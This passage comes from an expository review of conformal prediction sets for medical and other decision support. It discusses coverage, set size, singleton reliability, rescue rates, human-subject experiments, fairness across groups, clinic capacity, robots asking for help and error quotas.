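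A fixed list of the model's top five genes included the correct gene for 83.9% of the test patients. Pontikos and colleagues also built conformal sets with a 90% coverage target, using 677 other patients for calibration. These sets included the correct gene for 90.5% of the test patients and had 8.1 genes on average. The extra 6.6 percentage points of coverage took about three more genes per patient on average. Random lists would need about 57 genes to reach 90% coverage, so the conformal sets are highly informative. But an average of 8.1 could mean about eight genes for nearly everyone, or a single gene for many patients and lists of thirty for others, and these would place very different demands on a clinic.

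Whether eight genes are too many depends on what the doctor can do next. A genetic test can examine many genes at once and often finds several suspicious variants. Eye2Gene can help the doctor decide which of them explains the disease by showing which genes fit the appearance of the retina. A longer list does little harm here, and the ranking matters more than the cut-off. In places without genetic testing, where Pontikos and colleagues also hope to see the system used, the doctor has no good way to narrow down the eight genes.

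Even a long list may be much better than what the doctor could manage alone. Eight specialists, each with 5 to 15 years of experience in these diseases, looked at one image from each of 50 patients and named their five most likely genes. They could choose from 36 genes and included the right one 29.5% of the time on average. Eye2Gene's top five, chosen from all 63 genes using the same images, included it 76% of the time. (In practice the specialists would also have had the patient's history and other tests.)

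The coverage figure applies only to patients whose gene is among the 63. Researchers have linked about 280 genes to these diseases. The 63 account for over 90% of the European patients with a known genetic cause, but patients with any other gene get a list that can't contain the right answer. Results also varied between hospitals. The top five genes included the right one for 90% of patients in Oxford but only 70% in Tokyo, where there were 60 patients. Most of the variation arose because different genes were common at different hospitals. A threshold calibrated in London may therefore give lower coverage in Tokyo.

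### Why coverage doesn't make singletons safe

Singletons can be right less often than the coverage figure suggests, as the earlier example of 1,000 patients showed. A clinic that tried to avoid both problems by acting on singletons automatically and sending all longer sets to a doctor might therefore make more errors than it expected. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* criticises published studies that kept only the singletons to raise accuracy.

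The paper gives an example with two labels, such as tumour and no tumour. Here are two tests that both have exactly 90% coverage.

| | Correct singletons | Wrong singletons | Sets with both labels | Accuracy of the singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test X | 80% | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Test Y | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

With test X, a clinic could automate most of its cases and get about one in nine of those wrong, whereas with test Y every automated decision would be wrong. Test Y is an extreme case, but a clinic can't rule it out from the coverage figure alone.

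A little arithmetic shows how bad things can get. A set with all the labels is never wrong, so every error must come from a shorter set. Even if all the errors are singletons,

share of singletons that are wrong ≤ (1 − coverage) / (share of sets that are singletons).

With two labels and no empty sets, only singletons can be wrong, so their error rate is the overall error rate divided by the fraction of sets that are singletons. If coverage is 90% and 40% of the sets are singletons, exactly a quarter of the singletons are wrong. A clinic could ask for higher coverage, but this would usually turn some singletons into sets with both labels, leaving fewer cases to automate.

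In the Parkinson's study, for example, the merged scores produced 298 sets that named only the atypical group, and 180 of these (60%) were wrong, although overall coverage was 90.1%. This happened because the atypical group is so small. About 10% of the 8,559 prediction sets for people with Parkinson's disease left that disease out, which makes roughly 865 errors. Only 118 of the 298 atypical singletons were correct, so a fraction of those errors is enough to outnumber them. A clinic that made diagnoses automatically from these singletons would misdiagnose most of the patients who received them.

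Single-label sets are often more accurate than other predictions, as they were for the skin images in the *Pitfalls* paper, where their coverage exceeded the target. But the paper attributes this to the classifier, which tends to be right when it is confident, rather than to the conformal procedure. The clinic could have selected the most confident predictions directly.

For a clinic that wants to automate its easy cases, the paper recommends selective classification. This method returns the top answer if its probability is at least some cut-off λ, and otherwise refuses to answer. The user picks an accuracy of 1 − α and a small failure probability δ. Labelled cases then determine a λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

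P(top answer is right, given that its probability is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee applies to the cases that the clinic automates, but it can require a lot of data. The paper tested the method on images of tissue that might contain a tumour, using a classifier that was already 97.6% accurate. With 1,000 labelled images, the accuracy it could guarantee stopped rising once the method refused about 40% of the cases, because too few were left to estimate the accuracy precisely. With 10,000 images, it could guarantee higher accuracy.

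A clinic that prefers to keep its conformal sets should at least use separate labelled cases to check how often the singletons are right for each diagnosis, since a good average could easily hide a group like the atypical singletons.

### What a longer list can save

A conformal set can still be more useful to a doctor than the top answer alone. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) predicted features of breast and lung cancers from microscope slides and measurements of gene activity. One task was to sort breast cancers into four types, which depend partly on a protein called HER2. For one patient, the classifier gave a probability of 36.8% to a type with low HER2 and 36.4% to the true type, which is HER2-negative. The top answer would have wrongly suggested that the patient could receive a drug for cancers with low HER2. The conformal set contained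 both types, along with "indeterminate".

A set with three of the four labels is large and rules out only one type of cancer. But the doctor can see that the HER2 status is uncertain, and there are standard laboratory tests for it. A set's usefulness depends on which labels it contains as well as how many. If one test can distinguish between all the labels in a set, three labels may be as easy to deal with as two.

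However, the conformal method may not account for all of the benefit. A doctor who saw 36.8% next to 36.4% would also have realised that the classifier gave no clear answer. Hu and colleagues compared the set with the top answer alone, not with a display of the probabilities.

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) gives similar examples from skin images, with a coverage target of 80%. Most sets had one or two labels on a collection with eight conditions, and several on a collection with twelve. In one case from the first collection, the classifier gave 43.9% to basal cell carcinoma and 42.5% to squamous cell carcinoma, which was the correct diagnosis. The set included both cancers and a third condition. In another case, the set listed the same three conditions but omitted the true diagnosis,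 a dermatofibroma, which is usually harmless. A doctor who saw three candidates could easily assume that the set covered all the plausible diagnoses.

### What the rescue rate measures

Hu and colleagues summarise the benefit of prediction sets with a rescue rate, which is the share of cases with a wrong top answer where the set still contains the true label. Across four tasks at α = 0.10, the rescue rate was 79.7%.

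A high rescue rate means little as evidence for conformal prediction unless we also know the size of the sets, because a method that always lists every label has a rescue rate of 100%. The table gives both for each task. For a rough comparison, the last column shows the rescue rate we would expect if each set contained the top answer and filled its remaining places with random labels.

| Task | Possible labels | Accuracy of top answer | Average set size | Singletons | Rescue rate | Rescue rate with random extra labels |
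|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, type of cancer | 4 | 64.1% | 2.00 | 31.0% | 72.6% | 33% |
| Breast, loss of DNA copies | 3 | 59.6% | 1.99 | 23.6% | 75.7% | 49% |
| Lung, site of tumour | 3 | 44.4% | 2.51 | 3.3% | 84.8% | 75% |
| Lung, site of biopsy | 3 | 45.6% | 2.55 | 1.4% | 87.3% | 78% |

The last column's figure for the lung biopsies comes from the average set size of 2.55 labels. Subtracting the top answer leaves 1.55 places for the two other labels, so when the top answer is wrong, a random choice would include the true label about 78% of the time. (This assumes that the sets are no larger in those cases. If they are larger, random labels would do even better.) The actual rate of 87.3% is only about ten points higher. For the types of breast cancer, the sets recovered more than twice as many true labels as random ones would have, so the classifier's output there did contain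 information about the alternatives.

The lung tasks are also a poor example of a diagnosis that a prediction set could help with, because a clinic normally knows where it took a biopsy. The three labels are the upper lobe, the lower lobe and "lung" with no further detail.

The rescue rate has a stranger property. When every set includes the top answer, the cases that the set adds to the correct ones are exactly the rescued cases, so

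rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

This formula reproduces all four rates in the table. Conformal prediction holds coverage near 90%, so the rescue rate depends mainly on accuracy, and it falls as the classifier improves. At 90% coverage, the rescue rate is 82% for a classifier with 45% accuracy, 71% for one with 65%, and 33% for one with 85%, so a hospital that compared two systems by their rescue rates would tend to choose the less accurate one.

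A rescued patient may still be misdiagnosed, because someone has to pick the true label from the set, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether doctors can. In the lung tasks, doctors would usually have to choose from two or all three of the possible labels.

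## How people decide with small and large sets

A person's chance of picking the correct label from a prediction set depends on the person as well as the set. Ding and colleagues describe two extreme users. An expert verifier recognises the true label whenever the set contains it, so the verifier's accuracy equals the coverage, and larger sets do not reduce it. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random, so when a set of four contains the true label, the guesser is right one time in four.

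At clinic 1 in the earlier example, the two most likely diagnoses include the true one for 78.4% of patients. A verifier would be right for all of those patients and a guesser for half of them, or 39.2% of all patients. With four diagnoses per patient, the verifier would be right for 93.1% of patients and the guesser for 23.3%. A size limit therefore hurts the verifier and helps the guesser, and most people are probably somewhere in between.

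### Conformal sets against three fixed suggestions

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports a 2024 experiment with 450 paid participants, who needed no special expertise. Each did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set built with RAPS.

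The researchers chose α so that the conformal sets would have the same coverage as the top-three sets on the calibration data. They told participants this coverage but showed no probabilities or ranking with either kind of set. The last column of the table gives the probability that the conformal sets would show at least as large an advantage by chance if both kinds of set were equally helpful.

| Task | Possible labels | Accuracy of top answer | Coverage, top three | Coverage, conformal | Average conformal set | p-value |
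|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.0008 |

Participants were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks, even though these sets had slightly lower coverage on the new cases. They were clearly faster only on the names.

On the emotion task, people given the top three labels were right 55.4% of the time, and people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time. With the top-three sets, a guesser would have been right about 31% of the time and a verifier 94%. In a follow-up, 50 new people got conformal sets from the same classifier with the same target coverage, but less careful tuning raised the average size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and these people were right 56.9% of the time. For sets of any given size, people did about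 equally well in both versions, but the version with larger sets had fewer singletons, on which people were most accurate. This is a reason to favour scores like that of Wang and colleagues, which produces more singletons.

The follow-up is weak evidence on its own. Each accuracy has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the paper doesn't claim the gap is significant. The main comparison is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show why the conformal sets helped, because they were both shorter on average and varied in size.

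Another possible explanation is that the top-three sets didn't show which label the classifier ranked first. On the emotions and the names, the classifier's top answer alone was more accurate than the participants were with any kind of help. Participants could identify that answer when a set had only one label, but not when it had three unranked labels. Ranking the three labels might have closed some of the gap.

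On the photographs, using a classifier with 83.3% accuracy instead of one with 61.1% helped people shown conformal sets much more than people shown the top three labels. The better classifier produced more conformal sets with a single label, while the fixed sets still had three. Classifiers have improved since 2024, so the same experiment might now favour conformal sets even more.

### A thousand possible labels

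Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got less favourable results. Their 600 participants labelled ImageNet photographs and could search through all 1,000 labels. They had either no help, the classifier's top answer, its top ten answers, or a RAPS set with a 95% target. Of the 25,000 photographs that the researchers could draw on, more than half had a set with at most one label, but 1,179 had a set with more than 100. (The paper's size groups skip 61 to 100 labels but still add up to 25,000, so this last group may really start at 61.)

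Each participant labelled 4 ordinary photographs and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost. The coverage guarantee didn't apply to the corrupted images, but coverage stayed high because the sets grew.

On easy, ordinary images, people did better with the model's top answer or top ten answers than with conformal sets. The table gives estimated accuracy for four other kinds of image and how often each list contained the true label.

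| Images | Average conformal set | Coverage, top ten | Coverage, conformal | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 100% | 90% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 60% | 90% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
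| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 20% | 90% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, people with conformal sets seem to have done best, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. On hard ordinary images with larger sets (51.1 labels on average), their accuracy was only 52.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people struggled to go through so many labels. But the images were also different, so some of the drop may have another cause.

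The conformal sets beat the top ten on the hard corrupted images mainly because the top ten so often left out the true label. But they weren't always better than no help. In the third row, people without help were right for 23.6% of the images, and a set of about 30 labels nearly doubled that. In the fourth row, people without help were right for 52.2% of the images. A set of about 91 labels made no difference there, and the top ten lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. Each of these comparisons uses only 10 or 20 images, so the figures could change a lot with other photographs.

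Differences between the two experiments explain most of the disagreement. In the three-task experiment, the conformal sets were shorter on average than the fixed ones, with about the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets with a list of ten labels and deliberately included as many images with large sets as with small ones. Half of their ordinary images had sets averaging about 35 labels, although only a tenth of all images had sets of more than 30.

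They also showed probabilities next to the top answer and the top ten, but not next to the labels in the conformal sets. This may explain why people did six points better with the top ten on the easy corrupted images, even though both lists always contained the true label. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its labels is. The user needs some strategy for choosing among them, which the coverage guarantee doesn't provide.

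Neither experiment measured how harmful a wrong choice would be. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma. Following up on possible melanoma may still be the better decision, because a delay could be so harmful. A study that counts only correct labels would mark that decision as an error and miss the benefit of a longer list that reminded the doctor of melanoma.

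### The same image with different sets

Large sets usually occur on hard images, so lower accuracy with large sets doesn't prove that set size is the cause. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* found that even people who weren't shown the sets did worse on the cases that had larger ones. To isolate the effect of size, an experiment has to show the same image with sets of different sizes.

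*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) did this on a large scale. With a fixed calibration set of 120 images, changing α can produce only 120 different thresholds, so the researchers could work out every possible conformal set for each of 1,200 photographs. They turned each set into a multiple-choice question and collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. (The paper calls them experts, but they were online participants sorting pictures into 16 everyday categories.)

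People were more accurate with smaller sets unless the images were very easy. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that size itself matters. But the participants had to choose from the set, which accounts for some of the effect. If someone has no idea what an image shows, removing six wrong options from a list of eight raises their chance of guessing correctly from one in eight to one in two. A doctor who is free to ignore the list might not gain as much.

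The researchers also tested a version with an "Other" option, which let people choose a label outside the set. Accuracy was lower than when people had to choose from the set. But people who must choose from the set can't pick the true label if the set leaves it out, even if they would have picked it on their own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and how often this harm occurs.

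A prediction set that omits the right answer can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 online participants count shapes in cluttered pictures shown for one second each. Each person guessed a range of three consecutive numbers, looked at a prediction set from an AI model, and could then revise the range. With one version of the system, people whose first range contained the right number dropped that number 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% of the time when the set omitted it. The AI may have failed more often on the harder pictures, where people were also less sure of themselves. But people randomly assigned to a version that omitted the right number more often also gave up more right answers.

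Limiting the size of prediction sets could help or hurt people's decisions. Smaller sets make the true label easier to find when it is included, but they omit it more often, and people may then abandon a correct answer of their own.

### Tests with doctors

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, who may be closer to the random guesser than specialists are. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 cardiologists on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One group got a single suggested diagnosis for each recording and the other got a set. It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, meaning the researchers only simulated a working AI system.

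The cardiologists who got sets were significantly more accurate, especially on complex cases, where the difference was 0.53 standard deviations, and among those with less than ten years of experience, where it was 0.67. Short written explanations of the advice improved accuracy further.

This is good evidence that several suggestions can help a doctor more than a single suggestion can. But Folgado and colleagues compared sets with single answers, not small sets with large ones, so we can't tell from their results how many diagnoses a cardiologist can use. We also can't tell how a real classifier's long lists or missing diagnoses would affect doctors, because the study simulated the AI.

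*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfGuide, a system for chest X-rays. One X-ray can show several of 14 possible findings, so ConfGuide chooses a list of findings using conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits the average share of true findings left off the list. An AI model then writes arguments for and against each finding on the list, and a doctor makes the final decision.

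Set size was a serious problem here. With a limit of 10% to 15% on missed findings, the average list had 11.57 of the 14 labels. Banerjee and colleagues chose a limit of 45% instead, partly because the results were stable around that value, and the average list shrank to 7.3 labels. On the test images, these lists left out 43% of the true findings on average, and the doctor could only reject findings from the list, not add any. A hospital would hardly accept so many missed findings, and the lists still contained about half of the possible labels.

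Most of the "doctors" in the experiment were language models. On a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed findings, GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1 out of 100 when it reviewed the listed findings without the written arguments and 50.8 with them. A second model improved from 42.3 to 48.9. But the lists included 8 of the 9 collapsed lungs in the test images, and both models rejected all 8 after reading the arguments. Only two human clinicians took part, and each made 15 decisions. The arguments helped them with some findings but not others, and Banerjee and colleagues say that only a much larger study with people can settle whether the system works.

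### Set size as a sign of difficulty

The main objection to fixing the size in advance is that users can judge how hard a case is when the size varies. A doctor can move on quickly from a single diagnosis but has reason to slow down or order a test when there are six. If every patient gets three diagnoses, easy and hard cases look the same. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), which studies suggesting drafts to people writing peer reviews, treats fixed size as a limitation for this kind of task and recommends conformal sets. However, its participants said that choosing among several drafts took more mental effort.

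Some evidence supports the objection. In the three-task experiment, people without help were slower and less accurate on the cases with larger conformal sets, so set size did reflect what people find difficult. People also seemed to trust the conformal sets about as much as they should. On the photographs, where the stated coverage was 94%, they chose a label from the conformal set 95% of the time and from the top three 97% of the time. On the emotions, where the stated coverage was 92%, the figures were 92% and 94%. But these differences are small, and the averages don't show that people rejected the particular sets that omitted the correct label.

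Variable sizes can also help someone who ignores what they say about difficulty. At clinic 1, listing three diagnoses for every patient would give the random guesser an accuracy of 29.5%. With the variable sets from the earlier example, patient A gets one diagnosis, patient B four and patient C six, and the guesser's accuracy is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.91/4 + 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 62.5%.

The guesser treats every set the same way and gains mostly because the sets for the many patients like A contain only one diagnosis. So the better results with conformal sets in 2024 don't prove that people used set size as a warning. People may have benefited just from getting more sets with only one option.

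The usual reply to the objection is that a system can show difficulty separately. It could list three diagnoses for every patient and add the classifier's probabilities or a note that the case is unusually uncertain. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) uses a trust score, a single number for how reliable a whole set is. A person can read such a number in a second, which is faster than working out from a list of 50 labels that an image is hard to classify.

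Set size can also be a confusing sign of difficulty, because a hard case like patient C can get either an empty set or a long one, depending on the score. A separate rating avoids this, but it has to be accurate, and a neural network's raw probabilities often aren't. According to Hullman and colleagues, the strongest methods for correcting them need too much data to be practical when there are many labels.

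These experiments give good reasons to want short lists and as many singletons as possible. They don't show whether people need the size to vary to recognise hard cases, because none of them compared variable sets with fixed sets that came with a reliable difficulty rating. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this comparison by testing a top-ten list with probabilities. That list did better than conformal sets on easy images but worse on hard corrupted ones, where it often left out the true label. A more direct test would show everyone the same three labels and tell only half the participants how uncertain the classifier is.

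### When some groups get larger sets

If a classifier is less accurate for one group of people, that group will often get larger sets or lower coverage. The usual fairness standard is equal coverage, which a hospital can achieve by calibrating each group separately. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this leads to equally good decisions. (Three of them had also worked on the three-task experiment.)

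Prediction sets can improve people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. The disparate impact is the difference between the largest and smallest group improvements, each measured against the accuracy of people who had no help. If the sets raise accuracy by ten percentage points for younger patients and four for older ones, the disparate impact is six points. In randomised experiments on three tasks, sets with equal coverage across groups led to more disparate impact than sets built with a single threshold for everyone.

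Cresswell and colleagues argue that equalizing coverage across groups makes set sizes more unequal. Suppose a single threshold gives 94% coverage for an easy group and 86% for a hard one. To bring both to 90%, a hospital has to enlarge the hard group's sets and shrink the easy group's. People then find the easy group's cases even easier, while the hard group's larger sets help them less. The researchers therefore recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead.

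In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended this work by replacing the human participants with language models, which let them test more methods at low cost. They measured unfairness by comparing how much the sets changed each group's odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A value of 51% means the sets multiplied the odds by a factor 51% larger for the group they helped most than for the group they helped least. The table compares the earlier results from people with the new ones from language models.

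| Task and groups | People, one threshold | People, equal coverage | Language models, one threshold | Language models, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Equal coverage made the outcomes less fair in all six comparisons, but the language models predicted the size of this effect poorly. On the biographies, equalising coverage barely changed the models' results but made people's results nearly three times as unfair. Liu and colleagues therefore present the language models as a cheap first check rather than a replacement for human studies.

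They then compared five conformal methods on these three tasks and a fourth, predicting people's income bracket. On every task, methods tended to be fairer when set sizes differed less between groups, and less fair when coverage differed less. Each trend rests on only five methods, which also differed in other ways, so the trends don't prove that equal set sizes cause fair outcomes. The best compromise was to group labels of similar difficulty, regardless of which people they belonged to, and calibrate each group of labels separately.

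One of the five methods was backward conformal prediction, which starts from a size limit. It was the fairest method on the two occupation tasks, but on the other two it was clearly less fair than grouping the labels. On all four tasks, it improved the language models' accuracy less than grouping the labels did. Its sets were also larger than those from a single threshold on every task. On the photographs, for example, they averaged 3.50 labels instead of 2.62. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether controlling the size is unhelpful in itself or whether these sets were too large.

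Making set sizes equal across groups shortens the lists for the group that is harder to classify, so they leave out the true label more often. If that label is a dangerous disease, a hospital may prefer a longer list for those patients even if doctors find it harder to use. A small disparate impact isn't enough to justify a method. Listing every possible diagnosis for every patient would give all groups equal set sizes and coverage. It would also have no disparate impact, but only because the lists wouldn't help anyone.

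## Decisions with limited time, tests and money

A doctor can spend longer on one patient who gets a set of six diagnoses, but if many patients get long sets on the same day, the clinic can run out of tests, even if the average set is short.

### A clinic with room for 300 tests

Suppose a clinic sees 120 patients a day, and each label in a patient's prediction set requires one follow-up test. The sets average 2.3 labels, with a standard deviation of 2, and the clinic can do 300 tests a day. Expected demand is 120 × 2.3 = 276 tests, so the clinic seems to have 24 to spare.

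If the set sizes are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is 2 × √120, or about 22 tests. The total roughly follows a normal distribution, and the capacity of 300 is 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. Demand therefore exceeds capacity on about 14% of days.

Hard cases often come together, for example when a virus brings in many patients with the same vague symptoms or a faulty scanner blurs a whole morning's images. If the sizes of any two sets on the same day have correlation ρ, the variance of the daily total is

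120 × 2² × (1 + 119ρ).

A correlation of only 0.02 more than triples the variance and doubles the number of days on which the clinic runs out of tests.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of daily total | Days over capacity | Average shortfall on those days | Tests needed to cope on 95% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 14% | 11 | 312 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 28% | 25 | 342 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 34% | 38 | 371 |

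The average set has 2.3 labels in every row, so a clinic can't tell from the average alone which row describes it. It can find out by adding up the set sizes of last year's patients for each day.

If the tests can wait until the next day, the clinic will eventually catch up, because average demand is below capacity. If they can't wait, staff will have to skip some, probably those for the least likely labels. The coverage guarantee applies to complete sets, so coverage then falls below the target on the days with the most hard cases. Raising the coverage target makes the shortage of tests worse. If the average set grows to 2.6 labels, expected demand is 312 tests and the backlog never clears. A limit of two labels per patient would keep demand at or below 240, but the clinic could no longer choose the coverage.

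### Robots that ask for help

A person's attention can also be the scarce resource. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Calibration with the basic score turns these probabilities into a prediction set. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks one. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one on it, the robot should ask which bowl to use.

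Most tasks take several steps, and each step affects what the robot faces next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore give each calibration task one score, from the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. The sets for a new task then have the chosen probability of containing the correct action at every step. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the steps, the task succeeds with the same probability.

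In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. Its prediction sets averaged 1.72 options, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of tasks. Someone supervising ten such robots would get about six questions each time all ten took a step.

A weaker model needs even more supervision to meet the same target. In kitchen tasks where the target was to choose the right plan 85% of the time, the main model asked for help 67% of the time, and GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested without the physical robot, asked 86% of the time. Both met the target.

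A set of two options and a set of five both interrupt the person once, so the share of sets with only one option matters more here than the average size. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) warn in *CoFineLLM* that requests for help can become too frequent to be practical at strict coverage levels, and they retrain the language model to reduce them. Their extra training penalty applies only when a set contains both the correct action and a wrong one, so the model isn't rewarded for narrowing a set that lacks the correct action. They report fewer requests than with either ordinary training or an earlier kind of conformal training.

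A robot can also interrupt people less often by tolerating some uncertainty. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings and ask for help only when the prediction set exceeds a size limit.

| When the agent asks | Steps with a request | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
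| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The limit of eight looks like a good compromise. Asking about every set with more than one action would double the requests, to two steps out of three, and raise the success rate by less than eight percentage points. But the helper in these tests was a program that always knew the right move. A tired person might do worse, especially when asked that often.

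The size limit also weakens the guarantee. If a set has five actions and the agent takes the one it ranks highest, coverage only implies that the right action is probably among the five. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using complete runs of a task, each marked as a success or a failure, to calibrate how uncertain a robot must be before it asks for help.

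### The price of an error quota

Sometimes the scarce resource is the capacity to correct errors. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a factory that predicts a list of possible faults for each part. Workers must prepare more tools for longer lists. If a list omits the true fault, someone has to correct the error immediately, and the factory has capacity for one correction for every ten parts. It can save unused corrections for later but can't use future ones early.

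The number of sets that have missed the true label must therefore stay within a quota after every case, not just at the end:

misses in the first t cases ≤ αt, rounded down.

With α = 0.1, this allows no misses in the first nine cases and at most one in the first 19. Ordinary 90% coverage doesn't guarantee this. Even if each set misses independently with a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one miss in the first nine cases is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

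To guarantee staying within the quota, the method must return every label whenever another miss would exceed it, so the first nine sets must be full. At a clinic with six possible diagnoses, the first nine patients would need 54 tests, instead of about 21 at an average of 2.3 per patient. Later, an unlucky run of misses can use up the quota, and the next patients all get full sets again.

Liu measures the price of the quota as the extra set size it requires:

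price = (expected total size of T sets) − T × (smallest average size with miscoverage α).

The second term is the best a method could do without the quota. The lower limits on the extra set size caused by the quota hold even for a method that knows the population perfectly, so collecting more data can't remove them. How fast this extra size must grow depends on when one adds up the sizes.

| When one measures the extra size | Growth of the lowest possible price |
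|---|---|
| After the last case, with T known in advance | log T |
| At the point up to T where the expected extra size is largest | T^(1/3) |
| At the worst point of each run, chosen afterwards | √T |

The cube root comes from a trade-off between two sources of extra set size. Suppose a method keeps a reserve of about L unused misses. This reserve adds an amount proportional to L to the total size of the sets, because they have been larger than the quota required. But a small reserve forces the method to keep adjusting its error probability, typically by about 1/L per case. Lowering the error probability usually enlarges the sets more than raising it by the same amount shrinks them, so each adjustment adds a net amount proportional to 1/L². Over T cases this adds up to T/L². The two amounts balance when L = T/L², which gives L = T^(1/3). If the last case is known in advance, the method can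 use up its reserve by then, and the extra set size grows only with log T.

These rates depend on how quickly sets grow as coverage rises. If all outcomes are equally likely, as with the die, each extra percentage point of coverage adds the same amount to the average set size, and the increase is always less than the size of one full set.

The extra set size per case due to the quota shrinks over time, because the total grows like T^(1/3) and so only doubles when the number of cases, T, increases eightfold. In a simulated example with 16,380 cases and α = 0.1, the largest expected extra size was 18.9 full sets with Liu's standard method and about 5.7 with the best possible method. Without the quota, the sets would have added up to about 14,400 full sets, so the quota increased the total size by around 0.1% or less.

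On real data, the quota lengthened the intervals more, but still modestly. Liu predicted California house prices with two models, using an existing method that adjusts its intervals after each error. Without a quota, every run exceeded the limit, by up to 12 errors. Returning the full range whenever the quota was used up prevented this and made the average interval 2.9% longer for one model and 4.1% longer for the other.

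A clinic could therefore probably work with such a quota if it has many patients and can get through the first day. It would also have to learn each true diagnosis soon after the prediction. Liu shows that a fixed delay doesn't change the growth rates, but some patients never get a confirmed diagnosis.

### When extra labels are free

So far we have counted every label equally, but a doctor has to choose an action, and several labels may call for the same one. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, had two dermatologists specify how bad each of four actions would be for each of eight skin conditions. The table shows these losses for five of the conditions, where a loss of 0 means the action is the right one.

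| True condition | Routine follow-up | Dermatology referral | Biopsy | Urgent specialist care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Benign keratosis | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Melanoma | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If a set contains only the first three conditions, routine follow-up is right for all of them, so the doctor can choose it without knowing which one the patient has. A set containing a mole and melanoma is smaller but much harder to act on. Its worst-case loss is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for a referral, 3 for a biopsy and 6 for urgent care, so a cautious doctor would choose the biopsy. If the set contains only melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, urgent care is right for both.

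### The worst-case rule

This way of choosing an action is called the max-min rule: find the worst loss that each action could have among the labels in the set, then take the action for which it is smallest. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, worked out what the rule is good for. (They use utilities instead of losses, which only reverses the sign.)

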